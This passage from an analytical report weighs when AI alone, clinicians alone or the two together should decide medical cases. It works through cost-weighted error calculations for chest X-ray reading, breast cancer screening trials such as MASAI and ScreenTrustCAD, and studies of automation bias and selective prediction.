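For the two main findings, the median cost of a false alarm was 0.489 of the cost of a miss, which converts to k = 2.0. The middle half of the estimates ranged from k = 3.7 to k = 0.8, or thresholds from 21% to 56%. Two radiologists who agree that a patient has a 40% chance of an opacity could therefore make opposite recommendations without either misreading the X-ray. Across all the conditions in the study, including those without AI predictions, the median k was 0.7, so a false alarm counted for more than a miss.

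These figures are weak evidence of how much a miss harms a patient. The cases were historical, so the decisions did not affect patients, and the bonus was for accurate probabilities rather than good recommendations. Radiologists also usually report what they see and leave follow-up to the treating doctor, as stated in the study's instructions.

The researchers then looked for the best delegation rule. For each case, the rule looks at the AI's probability and chooses AI alone, human alone or human with AI, whichever has the smallest value of

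m × V + C.

m is the cost of one miss in dollars. V is the expected decision loss measured in misses, which is the chance of a miss plus 1/k times the chance of a false alarm. C is the cost of human time. The researchers set it at $10 per patient, roughly what they paid, whether or not the radiologist saw the AI's output. They assumed the AI alone costs nothing to run. The formula is the expected cost used throughout, converted into dollars, with a false alarm costing m/k.

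Invented figures show how it works. Take 100 patients to whom the AI gives a probability near 50%, with k = 2.

| | Misses | False alarms | V per patient | Cost per patient, m = $100 | Cost per patient, m = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8 | 30 | 0.23 | $23 | $230 |
| Human alone | 7 | 16 | 0.15 | $25 | $160 |
| Human with AI | 7 | 22 | 0.18 | $28 | $190 |

A radiologist working alone reduces the loss by 0.08 misses per patient compared with the AI. That reduction is worth more than $10 when m exceeds 10/0.08, or $125. A radiologist working with the AI is never the best choice here, because this option costs as much as the radiologist alone and leads to costlier errors.

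The results for airspace opacity follow the same pattern. When a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As m rises, radiologists should be involved in more cases, up to 51%, and in most of these they should decide without seeing the AI's output. A miss cost below $100 implies a false alarm cost below $50, and a follow-up scan can easily cost more than that, so the higher values of m are the realistic ones.

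The other 49% of cases stay with the AI however large m becomes. When m is very large, $10 of human time is negligible, and these cases stay with the AI because its decisions are at least as good as those of radiologists with or without AI help. A radiologist reading every opacity case unaided takes 2.8 minutes per patient and incurs a loss equivalent to 12.4 misses per 100. The best division of cases lowers that loss and saves $4.90 of time per patient.

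If radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own correctly, the AI alone would decide only 21% of cases at m = $10,000, and a human with AI would decide most of the rest. The main obstacle to human involvement in this experiment was therefore how radiologists used the AI, rather than a lack of useful knowledge.

Raising m gives misses and false alarms more weight but keeps the ratio between them at the estimate of about 2, so the calculation behind the 49% does not test whether radiologists can prevent the worst errors in those cases. Someone who thinks a missed opacity is 20 times as bad as a false alarm needs a different calculation, with a threshold near 5% for both the radiologists and the AI. The patients the AI scores below 20% would matter most in that calculation. In that group, the AI alone came closer to the standard than radiologists who saw its output, but its good average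 could include a few serious misses, which a higher k would weight more heavily.

Two simplifications also affect the shares. The rule treats each finding separately, but a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check for an opacity can look for other findings with little extra effort, so the calculation overstates the cost of human reading. It also ignores that radiologists may read differently when they know they receive only the cases that are difficult for the AI.

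### Expert consensus and the AI's apparent lead

The specialists' verdict is a consensus, not a confirmed diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues defend it by arguing that many chest conditions have no definitive test and that having a panel read every case avoids the selective labels problem. However, the panel cannot detect an error that all five specialists share.

The AI's ranking depends heavily on whose consensus counts as the correct reading. When the researchers replaced the Mount Sinai specialists with the consensus of the other participants, the AI fell from the 78th percentile of radiologists to the 43rd or 48th, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. The two kinds of consensus agreed on about 89% of cases, so the AI's lead over the typical radiologist comes from the other 11%. Using the participants' consensus may overstate the accuracy of radiologists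 who share the same habits, but it is still hard to be confident that this AI was better than most of them.

The finding that AI help had little average effect is more robust. Under five alternative standards, the estimated effect ranged from an improvement of 0.006 to a worsening of 0.019, compared with average distances of roughly 0.14 to 0.25.

Turning the five specialists' probabilities into a yes or no causes a further problem when errors are weighted by cost. If the specialists put the probability of an opacity at 40% on average, the standard records it as absent, and a radiologist who recommends follow-up is counted as raising a false alarm. But with k = 2, the threshold for follow-up is 33%, so the specialists' average makes follow-up the right decision. The researchers repeated the accuracy comparison with a cut-off of 30%, and the AI stayed at the 78th percentile.

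The standard also gives every opacity the same weight. The AI beat 89% of radiologists at finding atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue that is often minor, but only 43% at finding pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, which can be an emergency. These percentiles are rough because there were so few positive cases, but they are a reason not to assume that an AI with a good overall score is equally good at finding the most dangerous conditions.

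Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, used a stronger reference, checking a commercial AI and one emergency physician against CT scans. The 920 emergency patients in the study had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan within four hours. The AI and the physician made partly different errors, and combining their independent findings raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. This supports the view that a person can find disease that the AI misses, though with more false alarms. The physician never saw the AI's output, so the updating mistakes described above could not occur. The sample also includes only patients for whom a doctor thought a CT scan was worthwhile, and the human reader was a single emergency physician rather than a panel of radiologists.

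### Newer systems

CheXpert is seven years old, and more recent comparisons have mixed results. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of systems designed to read without a human, cites one study in which a specialised AI detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' clinical reports. The review also gives sensitivity and specificity for two datasets. The last column below adds the cost ratio at which the AI alone starts to have a lower expected cost than the radiologists, assuming that 15% of patients have an abnormality and ignoring the cost of reading time.

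| Dataset | AI: sensitivity / specificity | Radiologists: sensitivity / specificity | AI alone is cheaper when k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1 | 98% / 38% | 48% / 96% | 6.6 |
| CXR-14 | 95% / 71% | 54% / 94% | 3.2 |

The review's conclusion that AI performed better overall holds on these two datasets only for someone who weights misses heavily. At k = 2, the ratio implied by the radiologists in the experiment, the radiologists have the lower expected cost on both datasets. Part of the gap may come from the AI's threshold, since a less cautious setting would have produced fewer false alarms.

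General-purpose models that can read images, such as those behind chatbots, were still less accurate than radiologists at reading chest X-rays in 2026. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested several of these models and two radiologists on yes-or-no questions about 200 chest X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question. Every model was less accurate than both radiologists. The radiologists saw the X-rays at only 512 by 512 pixels, which probably reduced their lead.

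RadLE 2.0, a test of 200 radiology cases, shows how much the comparison between AI and radiologists depends on the measure. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models and a panel of radiologists stated their confidence in each answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists in the share of correct diagnoses. But on the main score, which subtracts points for confident mistakes, the radiologists had 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 758. On the first version of the test, in September 2025, the best model was right about 30% of the time and radiologists 83%. The models have quickly caught up in accuracy but still make more confident errors. The penalty depends on the reader's confidence, not on the harm a mistake would do to the patient, so it only partly substitutes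 for a cost ratio.

Systems that draft whole radiology reports have also done worse than radiologists when used alone. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology of their company's previous model. Reviewers found its reports clinically acceptable in 65.4% of ratings, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

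Draft reports may nevertheless be more useful to a radiologist than a list of probabilities. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports preliminary results from Aidoc, which makes the system, on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialists who did not know which reports had involved the AI found discrepancies of likely clinical importance in 3.3% of chest X-ray reports written with it and 4.8% of those written without it, a difference of 15 per 1,000 reports. The measure leaves out trivial disagreements but does not separate misses from false alarms. If the result holds up, it contradicts Agarwal and colleagues' finding that AI help makes no difference on average, though they caution that their conclusions may not extend to generative AI.

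Better systems could raise or lower the value of m above which a radiologist is worth $10. In the invented example, that threshold would rise from $125 to $333 if the AI's own loss fell from 0.23 to 0.18 misses per patient. If better AI help instead reduced the loss of the human with AI from 0.18 to 0.12, that arrangement would become the best one for any m above $91. Finding out which of these applies requires error rates for the AI alone and for the human with AI on the same patients, but Aidoc's comparison covers only radiologists with and without the system.

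Records from routine practice show where radiologists depart from the AI. In data on scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists rejected 15.9% of the AI's positive results and diagnosed a clot in 2.8% of the patients it had cleared. Agreement rates alone don't show whether those extra diagnoses corrected serious misses by the AI, which would justify having a radiologist, or were new false alarms.

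## Breast cancer screening with AI

Researchers can more easily study whether radiologists catch an AI's serious misses in breast cancer screening than in ordinary hospital records. Screening programmes follow women for years after a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and an overlooked cancer often causes symptoms in that time. But such misses are rare, so even very large studies compare small numbers of cancers.

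### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, a practice called double reading. They can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. A recall that finds no cancer is a false alarm. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second radiologist therefore reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer found.

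An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, partly because fast-growing tumours are more likely to appear between rounds. They therefore include the most serious missed cancers.

Not every interval cancer is a reading error, because the tumour may have been invisible on the mammogram or may not have existed yet. According to Lång and colleagues, only about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs when researchers re-examined the earlier mammogram. The interval cancer count also omits some reading errors. If readers overlook a slow-growing cancer and find it at the next screening round, it counts as a detection.

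Counting the cancers found at screening also has a problem, because some of them would never have harmed the woman. This overdiagnosis is especially likely with in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Finding a harmless cancer may lead only to unnecessary treatment.

A randomised trial partly solves this problem, as it does for bail. Both groups should have about the same number of interval cancers that no reader could have seen, so any difference in their total interval cancers reflects a difference in missed cancers, plus chance.

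### The MASAI trial

The largest such trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomised 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading without AI. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Radiologists made the final decision on every mammogram.

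Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in the Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's press release *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
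|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (mostly larger than 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meant mainly to rule out a result much worse than standard practice. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin, so AI-supported screening met the non-inferiority criterion.

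The trial did not show a reduction. If the two arrangements were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. Lund University's press release nevertheless has "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, and a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) calls the 12% difference a clinically relevant improvement. The falls in invasive and larger cancers are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptions of the data.

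Weighting errors by cost also makes the 20% margin look generous. It allows about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. At k = 50, that is as bad as 18 extra false alarms per 1,000 women, which is more than the total of about 15 that standard screening produces.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, and with specificity unchanged it implies a lower expected cost at every k. But sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, so finding more cancers raises it, even if they are harmless. The percentages and interval counts imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next round, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and the favourable end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 33 fewer.

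Without AI, most of the extra cancers would have been found later or not at all. Finding an invasive tumour two years sooner may still save a life. Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,000 women and found that 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, for which the benefit of earlier detection is least certain.

The clearest gain was in radiologists' time. In that earlier analysis, they made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this saves about 740 hours for 40,000 women. AI-supported reading is therefore a good replacement for standard double reading at most plausible cost ratios, unless the true effect on interval cancers is near the unfavorable end of the confidence interval.

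A larger, non-randomised study in Germany supports this finding. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women whose radiologists chose whether to use AI. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and made slightly fewer recalls. Radiologists who chose to use AI may have differed from those who did not, or may have used it on different cases.

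Neither study had an AI-alone group, so both compare humans with AI to humans alone. MASAI does provide some evidence of what radiologists added when the AI's risk score was low. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, they found six cancers, or one for every 5,000 readings (about 100 hours of work). Among women with scores of 8 or 9, they found one cancer for every 212 readings. But the radiologists knew the scores and may have looked less carefully at mammograms the AI had rated as low-risk.

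### Why rare misses need large trials

MASAI included more than 100,000 women, but its results were still consistent with anything from a 35% improvement to an 18% deterioration. They were this imprecise because a trial's precision depends on the number of missed cancers, and almost none of the women had one.

Suppose a new arrangement halves the rate of a serious miss, from 1.0 to 0.5 per 1,000 women. The usual formula for the number of women needed in each group is

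n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which is the chance that the trial detects the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, n is about 47,000. Two groups of that size would contain roughly 47 and 24 misses, so the result of a trial with 94,000 women would rest on about 70 cancers. For a miss ten times rarer, detecting the same halving would take 470,000 women per group.

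The MASAI trial had about 53,000 women per group, enough to detect a fall from 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 to about 1.1. A trial would need about 590,000 women per group to confirm the observed fall from 1.76 to 1.55.

Between 20% and 30% of interval cancers were plainly visible on the earlier mammogram, so a reader who caught all of them would lower the interval rate by that much. A trial would need between 84,000 and 200,000 women per group to detect this reduction, so MASAI was too small to detect it reliably. AI could conceivably achieve a larger reduction, since in earlier retrospective studies the system used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer.

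Researchers need far fewer women if every reader examines the same mammograms, because only the cases on which the readers disagree affect the comparison. But such a study cannot compare interval cancers between readers. Once any reader's suspicion leads to a diagnosis, the woman is treated, and nobody learns whether her cancer would have surfaced before the next screening round.

### One radiologist added to the AI

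*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital that used this paired design and makes the comparison MASAI lacks. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists with access to the AI's findings decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what would have happened with each combination of first readers.

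| First readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1,295 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1,447 |

Nobody knows how many cancers all three readers missed, but that number is the same in every row and cancels out. Adding one radiologist to the AI finds 15 more cancers and causes 680 more false alarms. The radiologist therefore reduces weighted error only if

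k > 680/15, or about 45.

Chance alone gives the figure of 15 a 95% range of about 8 to 25, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 28 to 80.

The AI alone did very well compared with two radiologists, the standard practice in 2023. It found 4 fewer cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and caused 764 fewer false alarms. At face value, these counts give the radiologists the lower weighted error only if k, the weight of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm, exceeds 191.

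Adding a second radiologist to the AI and the first radiologist seems to bring fewer false alarms per extra cancer found than adding the first did, probably because the two radiologists tended to flag the same harmless features. The second finds 8 more cancers and raises 152 more false alarms, a break-even of k = 19. If reading cost nothing, the AI alone would have the lowest cost up to k = 36 and all three readers together would have the lowest cost above that, so one radiologist with the AI would never be the best choice.

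Reading mammograms also takes radiologists' time. If each review counts as 0.02 false alarms, the illustrative value used earlier, having one radiologist read all 55,581 mammograms adds the equivalent of about 1,112 false alarms. The break-even k for adding that radiologist then rises from 45 to 119, and the second radiologist is worthwhile only above k = 158. At 50 readings an hour, this treats one false alarm as being as bad as an hour of reading, which seems too low for a recall that involves anxiety, more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. If a false alarm is as bad as five hours of reading, the break-even for the first radiologist is about 60.

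The severity of the extra cancers matters too. Thirteen of the 15 were invasive, but only three of those were larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes. If only those three count, there were 227 false alarms for each. But some of the smaller cancers would have become dangerous by the next screening round.

A different threshold for the AI could also change these figures. The researchers set the threshold in advance to suit an AI working alongside one radiologist. A lower one might let the AI find some of the 15 cancers by itself while adding fewer than 680 false alarms.

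### What the consensus discussion contributes

In ScreenTrustCAD, "AI alone" means that the AI was the only first reader. Two radiologists still decided every recall, and they chose not to recall 2,301 of the 3,162 women the AI had flagged. Without the radiologists, all 3,162 women would have come back for more tests.

Some of the women the radiologists dismissed may have had cancer. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists were more inclined to dismiss a case when they knew that only the AI had flagged it. If x of the 2,301 dismissed women had cancer, the discussion avoided 2,301 − x false alarms and added x misses, so it reduced weighted error as long as x was below 2,301/(k + 1). That limit is 50 cancers at k = 45 and 14 at k = 162. The discussion also took little human time, since the radiologists discussed 3,162 cases instead of reading 55,581.

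*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) is a South Korean study in which nobody filtered the AI's flags. It followed 24,543 women in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Breast specialists read each mammogram first without the AI and then with it. General radiologists did the same in a separate simulation.

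| | Cancers found | Recalls | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast specialist alone | 123 | 1,100 | 977 |
| Breast specialist with AI | 140 | 1,113 | 973 |
| General radiologist alone | 95 | 1,548 | 1,453 |
| General radiologist with AI | 120 | 1,690 | 1,570 |
| AI alone | 128 | 1,535 | 1,407 |

A breast specialist with AI found 12 more cancers and caused 434 fewer false alarms than the AI alone, so adding the specialist lowers the error cost at every k. If the reading time for each review is counted as 0.02 false alarms, the specialist is worth adding once k exceeds about 5. This result supports human involvement much more strongly than ScreenTrustCAD does.

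Part of the advantage comes from how the study counted cancers. The specialists decided who came back for tests, and the count included only the 140 cancers they had found with the AI's help. If the AI flagged a woman with cancer and the specialist dismissed the finding, the AI got no credit unless her cancer entered the count some other way. This is the selective labels problem again, and it means the AI alone could at best have equalled the specialists. The AI's low cut-off also suited a system whose flags a radiologist would check. Chang and colleagues note that an AI reading alone may need a higher cut-off.

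General radiologists using the AI found 8 fewer cancers than the AI did alone and raised 163 more false alarms. The difference in cancers found could easily be due to chance, but the higher recall rate was statistically significant. On these figures, a hospital without breast specialists might do better to let the AI read alone than to have a general radiologist make the final decision.

Together, the two studies suggest that skilled radiologists contribute most reliably by dismissing the AI's false alarms. The radiologists also found a few cancers that the AI missed. The evidence is weaker that people prevent rare and terrible misses, which is the usual argument for keeping a person involved.

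### Newer tests of AI reading alone

Researchers need to follow women for longer to find out how many cancers the AI would catch that radiologists overlook. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* applied a Google system to 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services and counted cancers over the following 39 months. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. The sensitivities are low partly because the long follow-up includes cancers that no reader could have seen at the time.

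These rates imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women. Per 1,000 women, the AI flagged 1.8 more cancers than the radiologist and raised about 9 more false alarms, so its expected cost was lower when k exceeded about 5. It also flagged 25% of the interval cancers, but recalling those women might not have led to earlier diagnoses, since further tests might have found nothing. The comparison is between the AI and a single radiologist reading alone, so it doesn't show what a radiologist would add to the AI.

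When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care, the new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed resetting. A programme that relied on the AI alone would have to detect such a shift without radiologists' readings for comparison.

Researchers in Spain tested a form of delegation in which AI alone cleared the mammograms it rated as low risk and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that, in a study of 31,301 women, this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% compared with standard double reading. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000. There were six more false alarms for each additional cancer detected, so the arrangement has a lower error cost than double reading if k is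 above 6, not counting the time saved. The number of interval cancers among women whose mammograms no radiologist read will be known only after follow-up.

### How much a missed cancer counts

The break-even ratios for human involvement in these studies range from below 5 to above 100, so whether to involve a human often depends on k. The main way to estimate k for mammography is to infer it from the threshold radiologists already use.

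Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, call the quantity "relative utility". It is the benefit of detecting a cancer rather than missing it, divided by the benefit of clearing a healthy woman rather than recalling her, which is k. Suppose radiologists become slightly more willing to recall. Their sensitivity rises by a small amount, Δs, and the share of healthy women they recall rises by Δf. With a base rate of π, the change is worthwhile if

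k × π × Δs > (1 − π) × Δf.

If radiologists have already chosen the best threshold, the two sides are equal there. The ratio Δs/Δf is the slope of the ROC curve at that point, so

k = (1 − π) / (π × slope).

In the trial data that Abbey and colleagues used, 0.59% of women had cancer, so (1 − π)/π was about 168. The slope was close to 1, and their preferred estimate of k was 162. Estimates ranged from 66 to 227 under other defensible choices, such as waiting a different length of time for cancers to appear or fitting a different part of the curve.

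Dutch data give much lower figures. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 radiologists to rate, during their normal work, how suspicious each mammogram looked. The researchers used the ratings to estimate what would happen at other thresholds. If radiologists flagged 5 more women per 1,000, they would find 0.14 more cancers, or one for every 35 extra false alarms. If they flagged 5 fewer, they would miss 0.27 more cancers, or one for every 18 false alarms avoided. The current threshold is therefore best only for someone whose k is between about 18 and 35.

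Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that Dutch radiologists already seem to have the optimal balance. But a person who accepts a k of 162 should want them to recall considerably more women. The method assumes that current practice is right and derives the values that would justify it, so it cannot show that the practice is right. Recall rates also varied across European programmes, from 1.4% to 9.6% among women who had been screened before, and differences in the women's cancer risk explain only part of that variation.

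The next table applies these estimates to ScreenTrustCAD. It shows the change in total cost for the 55,581 women, measured in false alarms, when one radiologist joins the AI as a first reader. A negative number means that adding the radiologist lowers the total cost.

| Cost ratio | Where it comes from | Reading time not counted | Reading time at 0.02 per mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 18 | Dutch radiologists, lower value | +410 | +1,522 |
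| k = 35 | Dutch radiologists, upper value | +155 | +1,267 |
| k = 66 | Abbey and colleagues, lowest | −310 | +802 |
| k = 162 | Abbey and colleagues, preferred | −1,750 | −638 |
| k = 227 | Abbey and colleagues, highest | −2,725 | −1,613 |

At the Dutch ratios, the AI should be the only first reader even if the radiologist's time is free. At a ratio of 162, the radiologist is worth including even at the higher price of reading time. These ratios give every missed cancer the same weight. To give aggressive tumours more weight, a programme would need a separate k for them and far more than 15 extra cancers to estimate what the radiologist adds.

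## Clinicians given wrong AI advice or none

The screening studies count the cancers found under each arrangement, but they don't show what a clinician does when the AI's output is wrong. To study this, researchers give clinicians cases that the AI is known to get wrong.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods, researchers at Ohio State University, developed a method called Joint Activity Testing. They test people and an AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and analyze each kind separately. They published their largest test in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past patients and rated their concern about each patient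 from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

Participants worked without AI, with the AI's estimate of the percent chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so they could notice a bad estimate.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its estimates were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A 100% fall means that participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other patients, and a larger fall means that they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients. Nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got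 wrong. The nurses knew enough to catch the AI's errors but stopped using that knowledge once they saw its estimate, which is severe automation bias. The annotations made little difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted the estimate.

An average would hide the harm in misleading cases. Suppose an AI is at its best in 95% of cases and at its most misleading in 5%. At the midpoint of each range, participants gain 60% in the first set of cases and lose 108% in the second, for an average gain of about 52%. The gain disappears only if harm counts about 11 times as much as benefit.

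We cannot get that weight from the experiment, because a concern rating is not a decision and so cannot be counted as a miss or a false alarm. The percentages also describe only the AI's best and worst cases, and most of the participants were still in training.

### When the AI withholds its advice

Selective prediction is meant to limit the harm from wrong advice by showing clinicians an AI system's output only when it is likely to help. Researchers usually test this by simulation and assume that clinicians who receive no advice behave as if the AI did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, checked that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

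The clinicians treated 45 patients with acute respiratory failure, described on screen from real hospital records. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none. The AI gave each patient a score for each disease, making 135 predictions. Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For 28 of the predictions, most of them wrong, the other 134 instead saw a message that the model "defers to you". Before starting, they had to confirm that this message implied nothing about whether the patient had the disease.

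The table covers only those 28 predictions. The false negative rate is the share of patients with a disease whom clinicians did not treat for it, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom clinicians treated for it.

| | Treatment accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician shown the AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
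| Clinician told that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong advice increased both false positives and false negatives. Withholding it brought false positives back to normal but left false negatives as high as with the wrong advice. Clinicians may have read the message that advice was withheld as a sign that the disease was absent, or thought more about the diseases whose scores they could still see. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

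The study does not report how many patients had each disease, which is needed to find the cost ratio at which the conclusion changes. However, the researchers set the AI's thresholds so that it predicted each disease about as often as it occurred. This makes misses and false alarms about equally common, so the disease should have been present in about half of the wrong predictions. On that assumption, hiding a wrong prediction is better than showing it as long as k is below 14. This figure is very uncertain because it depends on a difference of one percentage point in false negatives.

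Clinicians who saw the message made more errors of both kinds than those who had no AI, so they did worse at every k. But hospitals cannot remove the AI only where it is wrong, so a fair comparison has to include the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right and reduced both kinds of error. The next table combines the two sets, assuming that 41 of the 135 possible diagnoses were present, 14 of them among the 28.

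| | Expected misses | Expected false alarms | Lower error cost than clinician alone if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 8.39 | 24.0 | – |
| Clinician shown every prediction | 9.25 | 21.3 | k is below about 3 |
| Clinician with selective prediction | 8.85 | 18.5 | k is below about 12 |

If only 27 of the diagnoses were present, the limit for selective prediction would fall to about 6. Selective prediction is therefore better than showing everything, but a hospital that considers an untreated disease 20 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment might do better without the AI. If the wrong predictions were no more likely than the right ones to concern a disease that was present, selective prediction would have the lower cost-weighted error at every k.

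The clinicians caught some of the AI's errors. The AI alone was right on about 10% of the 28 predictions, and clinicians who saw them treated correctly 50% of the time. On the other 107, the AI was right 91% of the time and the clinicians 81%. Overall, both got about 100 of the 135 right, because the clinicians wrongly overrode about as many of the AI's answers as they corrected.

The evidence for a rise in false negatives is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy, not treatment, as their main outcome. Diagnostic accuracy recovered from 53% with wrong advice to 62% with the message, close to the 63% without AI. The false negative rate for diagnosis was 46% with the message and 39% without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. All participants did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the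 comparison. Among the 78 clinicians who had used AI tools at work, false negatives in treatment rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the rest. Experience with AI may help, but the clinicians who had it were also older and included more physicians.

### The deferral rule

The researchers chose which predictions to hide by looking up the right answers. A working system has to estimate which cases to hand over, and with costs attached the rule is to hand a case to a person when

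AI's expected error cost > review cost + person's expected error cost.

Agarwal and colleagues divided chest X-rays by this rule, measuring error costs in dollars. Here the unit of cost is again one false alarm. If a patient has probability p of being sick and the AI calls them healthy, the expected error cost is k × p. For a clinician who misses a share a of sick patients and wrongly flags a share b of healthy ones, it is k × p × a + (1 − p) × b.

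Take a patient with a 2% risk, with k = 20. The cost-minimising threshold is 4.8%, so the AI calls the patient healthy, at an expected cost of 20 × 0.02 = 0.40. Suppose that the clinician misses 31% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, and that a review costs 0.15. Handing the case over then costs

0.15 + 20 × 0.02 × 0.31 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.372,

which is less than 0.40, so the clinician should decide. But if learning that the AI has deferred raises the clinician's miss rate to 42%, as in the experiment above, the total becomes 0.416 and the AI should keep the case. A hospital that measures its clinicians' error rates in ordinary work and puts them into the rule may hand over too many cases. Singh and colleagues include an error rate for the human reviewer in their version, but it is the same for every case, which misses this effect.

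Neither a lower decision threshold nor a deferral rule based on the AI's own probability can catch the AI's confident mistakes, which may be the worst ones. If the AI gives a patient with cancer a risk of 0.1%, the expected error cost is only 0.02, far below the cost of a review, so no person reviews the case.

### CoDoC

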